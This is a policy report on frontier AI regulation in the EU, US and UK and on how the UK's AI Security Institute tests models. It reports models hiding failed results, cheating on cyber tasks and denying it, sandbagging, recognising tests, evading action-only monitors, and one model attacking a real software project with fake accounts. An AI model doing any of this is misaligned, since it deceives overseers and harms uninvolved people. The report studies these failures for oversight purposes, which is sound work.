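None of the state laws sets a minimum level of safety. If a developer's framework rules out releasing any model that gives substantial help with making a biological weapon, and the developer releases one anyway, California's attorney general can sue. The attorney general could not sue over the same release if the framework had never ruled it out. Outsiders can see from a published framework that it is lax, and an auditor in Illinois could find that a company ignores its own framework, but neither can make the company write a stricter one.

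SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. A company must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was reported hurt in the Hugging Face incident, and the agents had been in a test, so a company in OpenAI's position could argue that it had nothing to report. A law focused on catastrophes collects little information about near misses, which are more common and could show where the next catastrophe might come from.

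SB 53 covers internal use better than the European rules do. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of models that they use only inside the company, and send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Californian officials may therefore know more than European ones about a model that has not reached the market.

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. The state laws depend much more than the EU's rules do on publicity, whistleblowers and companies' wish to avoid lawsuits.

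California may go further. In November 2026 Newsom presented recommendations from a panel of experts on catastrophic risk. They include a power to halt dangerous releases, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill meant to ensure that developers could shut their models down.

### Federal control without a statute

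The United States has no federal law on frontier models, but the federal government has intervened more forcefully than any state. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls let the department restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, abroad or in the United States. An online service cannot easily tell which of its users in the United States are foreign citizens, which may be why the restriction affected everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the models were offline worldwide for 18 days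 and came back on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The argument is strong. A licence is permission that a company must have before it sells its product. If officials can take a model off the market within days, and have done so once, a developer would be reckless to release a powerful model without first knowing that they were satisfied with it. The order's disclaimer does little to change this.

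A real licensing law would give developers some protections they now lack. The legislature would have to state the test for approval, regulators would usually have to decide by a deadline, and a refused applicant could appeal. Under the present arrangement, the government has not published its testing framework. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still declining to release details in early November. A developer can learn what the government wants by negotiating with it, which is easier for a company with an office in Washington than for a new company. The public cannot check whether officials treat competing developers alike.

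The arrangement's main advantage is speed. No EU or state authority has taken a frontier model off the market, and any of them would probably need more than a few days to do it. But export controls are poorly suited to the everyday problems of frontier AI. They can stop a model from reaching foreigners, but they aren't designed to make developers improve their tests or report incidents. Rasser's title describes this gap well, since an official who can only order a shutdown will do so too late or too often.

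The June episode also affected countries that had no part in the decision. A British hospital or bank that relied on one of Anthropic's two models lost it for 18 days because of an American order. No British authority had the power to issue or lift that order.

### Whether Washington can override the states

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some of their federal broadband money. The order also called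 for a draft federal law to replace state rules.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override a state law by passing a federal statute (pre-emption), or a court can strike it down, for example because it interferes too much with trade between states. The order therefore put pressure on the states without changing what developers had to do. Illinois passed its law seven months after the order, and by November 2026 New York had opened its register of developers.

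Supporters of pre-emption argue that a developer that trains a model once and sells it everywhere should not have to comply with fifty states' laws, and that national security is a federal matter. The first argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because the three state laws are similar and a developer can meet all three reporting rules by following the strictest. It is more convincing for a small company that sells hiring software in states with quite different rules on automated decisions. The second argument is reasonable, but it supports passing a federal law on frontier models. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the unpublished testing framework would be most of what remained.

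### Britain's missing bill

Britain promised binding rules before any American state had them. The King's Speech of July 2024 referred to requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, and ministers expected to consult on a short bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had delayed the bill, partly to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. That June, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was planning a larger bill that would also deal with copyright. This delayed the legislation until the next parliamentary session, which opened in May 2026 without the bill.

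The pressure grew again after the Hugging Face incident. In September, MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new law and an oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain, from the model's developer to the organisation that uses it (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee was concerned about people who suffer discrimination or cannot get a remedy, whereas others who focus on developers worry about catastrophes. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes problems with design and testing before deployment, as well as fragmented regulation.

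In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not promise a bill.

Narayan (2026) used firmer language three weeks later in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, where he said "We will legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present with the early nineteenth century, when Parliament passed laws to protect children in mills but the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. Narayan concluded that laws achieve little without expert institutions, and he pointed to AISI's staff of more than a hundred technical experts. The comparison also weakens his argument, because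 the inspectors had a legal right to enter any factory, while AISI's experts cannot enter a developer's premises without an invitation.

On the same day, the Cabinet Office announced that it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules. These could cover loss of control, where an autonomous system evades human oversight, and could require reports of near misses as well as serious incidents. A near-miss rule would fill a gap in California's definition. But the stated aim was to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. If the duties fall on a hospital, officials may learn that an AI agent got into its network but not learn about the test from which the agent escaped. Ministers' separate proposal for a power to inspect AI companies would give officials a more direct way to learn about such tests.

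### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee opened its inquiry on 13 October. It heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). AISI and senior officials appeared last. The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, five weeks later.

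The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps. Most of them have at least a partial answer in the EU or the United States:

| Gap in the UK | Closest existing rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | California defines catastrophic risk, but developers set their own limits |
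| No statutory access to models | The EU's AI Office can demand access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Illinois requires annual audits from 2028. The EU code generally expects outside evaluators |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | California requires summaries of the risks of internal use |
| No safety evidence before release | Signatories of the EU code send a report to the AI Office |
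| No mandatory incident reporting | The EU, California and, from 2027, New York require it |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | The AI Office can order a provider to withdraw a model |
| Too few safeguards for irreversible release | The EU's systemic-risk duties cover open-weight models, but add no special check before release |
| Inadequate liability and redress | A new EU directive makes producers liable for defective software sold after 9 December 2026 |
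| Too little protection for whistleblowers | California protects staff who report catastrophic risks |

Irreversible release refers mainly to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer can switch off a chatbot on its own servers but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so any check has to come before publication. The committee noted that Chinese developers are producing more of these models and that the models will spread quickly because of their low price.

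The most consequential proposal is for a regulator with the power to halt a model, which would turn the weakest part of the British system into one of the strongest. At present, if AISI and a developer disagree about a flaw, the developer decides. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. Their willingness to share also depends on other governments, as a US request to withhold models from AISI showed.

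Alongside the regulator, the committee recommended a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, specific rules for known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. A general duty to prevent harm resembles British workplace safety law, which requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable even if no regulation mentions them. Such a duty would suit a technology whose dangers change every few months, but it would leave developers unsure what it required until a regulator or a court had decided some cases. Banks make the same complaint about the FCA's broad rules.

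A British halt order would have a limited effect. The committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. The regulator could stop a company from selling a model to British customers, but it could not stop a training run in California, and it could do almost nothing about model files hosted on a foreign server. Its leverage would depend on how much the company wanted British customers, and a ban would hurt those customers too.

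This is a serious objection to relying on the power to halt, but a weaker one to the rest of the list. Britain could require developers to provide access, evidence and incident reports as a condition of selling there, much as foreign drug makers must satisfy its medicines regulator. The EU already does this to American companies, but its market is several times larger than Britain's. Britain would have to keep the cost of compliance low enough for companies to accept, and it could start by asking for documents they have already written for the EU or California.

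### AISI's letter of 29 November

Eleven days after the committee's report, AISI's two directors sent the prime minister a four-page letter warning mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement. The government published it the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

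The directors gave evidence that developers have started to automate their research. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding equity.

AISI tracks how fast models' skills are growing by measuring the length of the cybersecurity tasks they can complete on their own. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that this length used to double every eight months, but by February was doubling in under five. The strongest models since then have improved faster still. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, and doubling every five months by about 5.3. The EU's Digital Omnibus, by comparison,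 took about eight months to pass.

In the half of their letter about control, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will always behave as its developers want, according to Faisal. Faisal also describes AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also read the reasoning of the model under review. In 85% of runs it suspected it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

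The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Some coverage made the letter sound more definite than it was. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributed to AISI the remark that self-improvement without humans "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that Burnham said this himself, between two quotations from the letter.

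The evidence still matters to the choice between regulatory approaches. If AI does a quarter of a developer's research, the developer is already using the model that does it, often before any customer has seen it. Sector regulators will not encounter that model, the AI Act may not cover it, and California requires only a summary of the risks.

### The prime minister's four principles

Burnham quoted the letter on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He proposed four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027:

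- **Control:** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency:** developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested that they might work inside the companies.
- **AI for good:** the public can be confident that AI brings benefits, and developers keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

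Byrne told him that these principles echoed the committee's report, and two of them do so closely. Transparency corresponds to the gap in incident reporting, and verification to the gap in checking safety claims. Embedding experts in a company would also let them see how it uses its models internally, which an annual audit would not. But the principle of control doesn't specify who may intervene. A developer that can stop its own model satisfies the wording, whereas the committee wanted a public authority to be able to stop the model when the developer doesn't want to.

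Byrne then asked whether the companies would accept the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry believed governments needed to intervene. That is encouraging, but companies that support intervention in general may still object to letting a particular inspector read a particular document.

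The government had not published a formal reply to the committee by early December. Departments normally have two months, so the reply would be due in mid-January 2027. The measures the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November are the best guide to what the reply may contain. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government will pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The one amendment it promised that day was a review of whether the bill's rules should cover government services, after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that was probably carried out with the help of AI tools. The government asked developers to be transparent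 and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, but announced no bill to require either.

The same week, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that holds conferences on foreign affairs, drafted the principles after King Charles invited companies to a meeting in Scotland two months earlier. They commit the signatories to a "human-centred approach" to AI, but no regulator can enforce them.

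The AI Security Institute (AISI) is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 December. Such standards can later acquire legal force, as they are starting to do in the EU. In October, however, AISI said it aimed to help an industry-wide effort and was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

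## What safety institutes do and how they test a model

A government that wants to restrict a frontier model first has to know what the model can do. Safety institutes let governments find this out for themselves instead of relying on tests by the developer, which profits from releasing the model. The United Kingdom set up the first institute, AISI, in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, some of which had British help.

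### Origins, focus and money

A week after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, explained the case for government testing to MPs (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He thought OpenAI had acted responsibly by testing GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, but said private companies do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them. OpenAI had been able to wait because it had no serious rival at the time, and Clifford expected strong commercial pressure to release the next version early.

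In May 2024 AISI reported a technical team of just over 30 researchers. In October 2026 Narayan put the number of technical experts at more than a hundred. AISI has recruited them on salaries below those in industry. It does not seem to publish a current total that includes its other staff.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more sharply on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and serious crime. He said its scientists would not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. This narrowed the institute's scope, because Clifford had told MPs in 2023 that he considered bias a safety risk. There is a good argument for the change, since a hundred specialists cannot study everything, and whether a model is biased often depends on how a bank or employer uses it, which sector regulators can judge better.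 But few of those regulators have the staff to test a general-purpose model for bias, so the change left no other body ready to do this work.

The 2025 spending review pledged AISI £240 million, as Pinsent Masons reported. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million that October for testing, research and technical standards. This addition is twelve times the £10 million ministers offered all regulators in 2024 for AI skills and tools. AISI also uses the government's public computers.

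### Agreeing on access and choosing a threat

AISI cannot demand a model, so an evaluation before release begins with an agreement. At the 2023 summit, nine leading developers agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks. The parties then have to agree on what access the testers get. Clifford's minimum was that governments should be able to test a model in every form that will be available to the public. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), the testers need to be able to do so too. If anyone will be able to download it, the testers need the whole model.

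The agreements also have to protect the testers' questions, because a weapons expert's questions could show an attacker what to ask. Clifford told MPs that AISI's agreements gave it "logging-free access" so that developers would not use AISI's inputs in future model versions.

AISI often needs more access to a model than the public gets. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. With these safeguards on, a tester may be unable to tell whether a model lacks an ability or the safeguards are blocking it. AISI therefore measures dangerous abilities with the safeguards off, and separately has specialists try to defeat the safeguards.

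The testers next decide which threat to study. AISI's main subjects include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and AI's influence on people's beliefs. Each is too broad to test directly, so the testers work out what an attacker would have to do. Someone stealing a company's research, for example, has to find a way into its network, obtain passwords, reach the right computers and copy the files. A model that excels at one step may add little to the danger if the attacker cannot do the others.

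### Designing the tasks and getting the model to try

The cheapest test is a set of questions that software can mark automatically. Testers can ask hundreds in an afternoon, but a model that can answer questions about laboratory work may still be unable to guide somebody through it. Longer written tasks are closer to real work but harder to mark. Human experts are slow and expensive, so testers often use another model to mark the answers, and AISI has developed a statistical method for checking how reliable models are as markers.

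The most realistic tests give the model tools and a goal. It might control a computer inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep its actions away from the outside world, and have to break into a simulated server. (This kind of sandbox has nothing to do with a regulatory sandbox.)

A model can also fail a test because the testers gave it unclear instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Testers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". They rewrite the instructions, give the model better software and let it work for longer. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that evaluators must let recent models read and write a great deal of text (a large "token budget") to see what they can do in cybersecurity. In 2026 AISI also showed that raising the limit on computing changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast frontier models seem to improve.

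A score therefore shows what a model can do on a given budget. If AISI stops a model after $50 of computing and a criminal is willing to spend $5,000, AISI's result will probably understate the risk. But testers cannot spend $5,000 on every task. AISI partly addresses this with a free program called optstop, which keeps running tests where the result is uncertain and stops where further runs would add little.

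### Comparing the model with people

A score of 60% means little unless the reader knows how people do on the same test. Testers can give the tasks to human experts, or describe each task by how long a skilled person would take. AISI uses the second method to measure the growing length of the cyber tasks that models can complete.

A third comparison is useful when the worry is that a model will help an amateur. Researchers split novices into two equal groups and give the model to only one. Suppose 5 of 50 people complete a laboratory procedure using web searches, and 15 of 50 complete it with the model's help. The model has tripled the success rate, though most people still fail. This evidence is more useful than a quiz score for judging how much the model adds to the danger, but it takes months to collect, and a developer may release two new models in that time.

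Human baselines also have weaknesses. Samples tend to be small because experts are scarce, and a specialist paid by the hour may not try as hard as a thief who expects to steal a million pounds.

### Who gets the results

AISI tells the developer what it found, ideally in time to fix any problems, and informs ministers and security agencies. For its first two years, it shared results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Secrecy is sensible for a working method of defeating a model's safeguards, but harder to justify for a general finding that a bank or its regulator could use, such as that a model leaks confidential data.

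The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) lists stronger safeguards among the results of the testing. Citing the science department's accounts, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's pre-release tests identified dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI does not issue a pass or a fail. A developer can fix a flaw and ask AISI to test again, or release the model without fixing it.

Other organisations can also act on a test result. After AISI's hardest cyber test in late 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of British intelligence that advises on computer security, told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. That makes sense if similar models will soon be widely available, but it leaves most of the work of protection to the potential victims.

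### The Inspect software

AISI runs many of its evaluations on Inspect, a program it wrote and released for free in 2024. Inspect sends tasks to a model, runs the model's tools and records what the model does, so research groups don't each have to write their own code for these steps.

An evaluation in Inspect combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. If the task is to find a password on a simulated server, the dataset contains the instructions and the correct password. The solver gives the instructions to the model, passes its commands to the server and returns the results, until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. The scorer compares the answer with the correct password. Inspect also keeps a transcript, so a researcher can check whether the model found the password by breaking in or by guessing.

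Researchers can use Inspect to run the same test on different models. AISI has published dozens of ready-made tests, tools for isolating agents from other systems, and a program for searching transcripts, which can be too long to read in full. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States.

The shared software makes results easier to reproduce, but it doesn't automatically make them comparable. If one institute allows a model ten times as much text as another institute does, their scores will differ even with the same code, so institutes need to publish their settings with their scores.

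### Zero Energy, a test of GPT-6.2 Astra

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI responded by building harder simulations, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had already solved it.

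Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the NCSC helped review the design. In earlier simulations, the designers deliberately left a weak route for the model to find. For Zero Energy they did not, and they followed many of the practices security experts recommend to real companies.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes separate systems for corporate work, management and research, with software that guards individual computers and a dedicated machine for administrators. The model starts on a computer that can reach the network, but it has no account on the network. It has to gain control of the research systems and prove this by recovering a scrambled version of the administrator's password.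 AISI gave the models this goal but no advice on how to reach it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Besides trying known tricks, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

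Several features of the simulation made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. No security staff watched for the intrusion or responded to it. AISI had turned off one Windows protection against password theft because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the model pose as a machine inside the network and skip the first stage of the attack.

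But real companies also have old software, forgotten accounts and employees who click on malicious links, and Zero Energy had none of these. A criminal who guided the model could probably do better than the model alone. The result is strong evidence that these models can break into a hardened but unmonitored network by themselves, but much weaker evidence that they could break into a bank whose security team works through the night.

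AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so an ordinary customer should not be able to repeat the attack. That protection depends on how long the safeguards would withstand someone determined to remove them.

### How much repeated failure proves

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but a run of failures is weaker evidence than it looks that a model cannot do a task. If a model has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n.

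If testers see no success in 60 attempts, they can ask how large p could be before such a run became implausible. The usual standard is 95% confidence, so they look for the p that would produce 60 straight failures only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The model could therefore still succeed about once in every 20 attempts. A quick way to approximate this rate is to divide three by the number of attempts, which here gives 3/60, or 5%.

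An attacker can make more than 60 attempts. At a success rate of 5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. If each attempt cost $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run did, 100 attempts would cost $16,800, which a large criminal group could easily afford.

| Attempts without a success | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
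|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The figures in the last two columns are upper limits. The true success rate could be zero, but no number of failed attempts can prove it. Even after 3,000 failures, the upper limit on the chance of success for somebody who tried 100 times would be one in ten. At $168 each, those 3,000 runs would cost AISI about half a million dollars for a single task.

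The same reasoning applies to successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but its true success rate could be as low as 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and if it had also made 12, its true success rate could be as high as 22%. The gap between the two models would still be far too large to be due to chance.

The calculation assumes that the attacker's attempts are like the testers'. Against a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the security team and make the next ones harder, although an attacker could avoid this by trying 100 different companies once each. An attacker could also have better tools than the testers, which could put the true risk above the calculated limit. Running more tests cannot correct for that, so testers have to work on elicitation as well as repetition.

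### Trends across two years

Single tests go out of date quickly, so AISI also tracks how results change over time. The latest edition of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on evaluations of more than 30 models since November 2023.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice | About 10% in early 2024 | About 50% |
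| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Success on simplified tests of skills a model would need to copy itself elsewhere | 5% in 2023 | 60% |
| Time for experts to find a general way round the safeguards against biological misuse, in two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |

The last row shows the most encouraging result. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the improvement at about 40 times. But AISI's testers still got round the safeguards of every system they tried, and seven hours is not long for a group willing to spend months planning an attack. The 40-fold figure also comes from one type of misuse and two models, so it does not show that all developers have improved.

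These success rates do not measure the probability of harm. AISI chose the tasks and the conditions, so a model that completes half of the apprentice-level tasks will not necessarily succeed in half of all simple attacks on real companies. The direction of change in a success rate is more reliable than any single percentage, as long as the tasks stay the same.

The figures are a year old, and Zero Energy suggests that the cyber results in particular understate what current models can do. AISI has updated one comparison, which shows that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on its cyber tests for most of 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind by the summer of 2026. If the current gap holds, defenders have about half a year from when AISI first sees a dangerous skill to when it appears in a model whose safeguards users can remove.

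### Models that recognise tests, and models that cheat

A model that can tell it is being tested may change its behavior, which makes the test a poor guide to how it usually behaves. GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in most runs of the AISI evaluation that Faisal described. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the agent's human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

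A model's ability to recognise tests most undermines tests of behaviour, such as whether it will deceive its users, because it will look safe if it behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. It could also affect tests of ability, because a model might deliberately do badly to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In an AISI experiment published in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform, and another team tried ten methods of finding them but could not do so reliably.

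Cheating, by contrast, raises scores. A model that finds the answer in a badly protected file shows some resourcefulness, but not that it can break into the server. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models in an AISI study had cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI used a separate program to look for cheating and regards its counts as minimums because the program may have missed some cases.

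One test in that study was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This triggered a security alert, but AISI found no damage or leak of information. The mistake was useful in that it showed how far the model would go when honest methods could not work.

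### Reasoning that testers can no longer read

Researchers can often learn why a model did something from its written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. If a model writes that it will pretend to have run a test, a person or another AI system can catch the deception. This method works only as long as models reason in writing and include what drives their choices.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make such checks possible during AISI's tests of unreleased models. Many were getting weaker, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. When AISI told recent models to escape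 from weak simulated sandboxes, they more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

This makes every surprising result harder for an evaluator to explain. A model that fails a task without writing down any reasoning may lack the skill or may be hiding it. Researchers can also study the activity inside a model directly, but AISI does not think any other method can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

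### Four days in November

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a model of that speed could finish only two consecutive runs in four days. Testers can run many copies at once, but they cannot speed up the work between runs, when they read transcripts, notice that the model misunderstood an instruction and design a better attempt.

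A short test can be enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, because one clear success proves it. Showing that a model is safe takes longer, because it requires many attempts and a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities. Pressure to release quickly therefore weakens findings of safety more than findings of danger. The developer may also change the model after testing ends, and users keep finding new ways to use it for months.

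### The July 2026 test

AISI's testing caused one of the most serious incidents of the year. In July 2026 it ran a cyber evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. The model went beyond the test and targeted a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

Security experts call this a supply-chain attack, because other people build the project's code into their own programs. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, it could have spread to users unaware of the project. In its disclosure, AISI described sustained, unauthorised action by AI agents against real people and organisations.

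Its researchers then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done it, and published the results that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, which counts against the explanation that it mistook the target for part of the exercise. When the researchers asked it about such an attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, so it could evidently identify the harm and still attack while pursuing a goal.

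Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also more often produced text stating that they were in a test, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. In other simulations that AISI described in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models had.

The break-in at Hugging Face the same month also began in a test, which OpenAI ran internally. Tests of dangerous abilities are unusually risky because they combine a capable model, a harmful goal and missing safeguards. AISI has since tightened the security of its evaluations, but in October it acknowledged that some of the work was unfinished.

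Cutting off the internet is the obvious precaution, but it makes a test less realistic, since a criminal's agent could look up manuals and download tools. AISI could copy the most useful material into the sandbox, though every test would then take more preparation. The extra work seems worthwhile when the safeguards are off, because AISI can correct an underestimate of a model's ability with a better test, whereas the maintainer of that project never agreed to take part in one.

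### Research and grants

AISI also looks for ways to make models safer. Its control researchers assume that a model may behave badly and study how developers could stop it from doing damage. One AISI team attacks the monitoring systems that frontier companies use on their own models, to find weaknesses before a misbehaving model can exploit them.

Another project tested whether developers can make a biological AI model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. In October 2026 AISI found that this worked and largely preserved the model's other abilities, but that users might be able to reverse it by training the model further. This matters most for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall.

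AISI also funds outside research. The Alignment Project, which it runs with partners, supports research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. By February 2026 the project had £27 million in funding and had chosen its first 60 projects. A separate £5 million programme, described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on misuse and on protecting critical systems.

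Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its most valuable asset and should do work that others cannot. The concern about staff time is fair, but AISI's researchers know which questions their tests could not answer, and an ordinary research council would struggle to choose projects on that basis.

### Incidents, ministers and sector regulators

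After the incidents of summer 2026, the government announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. According to Rough, the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* compared the team to first responders for cyberattacks. AISI and the NCSC are working out what a response should involve. The Cabinet Office expects a major incident with agents to spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments normally plan for. For example, an agent that has copied itself to servers in several countries might keep operating after its developer switches off the original.

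AISI gives ministers technical advice, as it did in its November letter to the prime minister. It also works on practical defence. The skill that makes a model dangerous in Zero Energy can also help defenders if they use the model before attackers do. In two government pilots, officials used frontier models to look for weaknesses in public bodies' computer systems, and found and fixed more than a thousand.

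AISI's help for sector regulators is harder to find. It has studied how to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which concerns Ofcom, and how models could assist fraud, which concerns the FCA. But it has published little about regular work with either regulator, and its focus on security excludes much of what they need. For example, the FCA would like to know whether a popular model underrates loan applicants with foreign names. AISI's engineers could test this, but bias has not been among its priorities since 2025.

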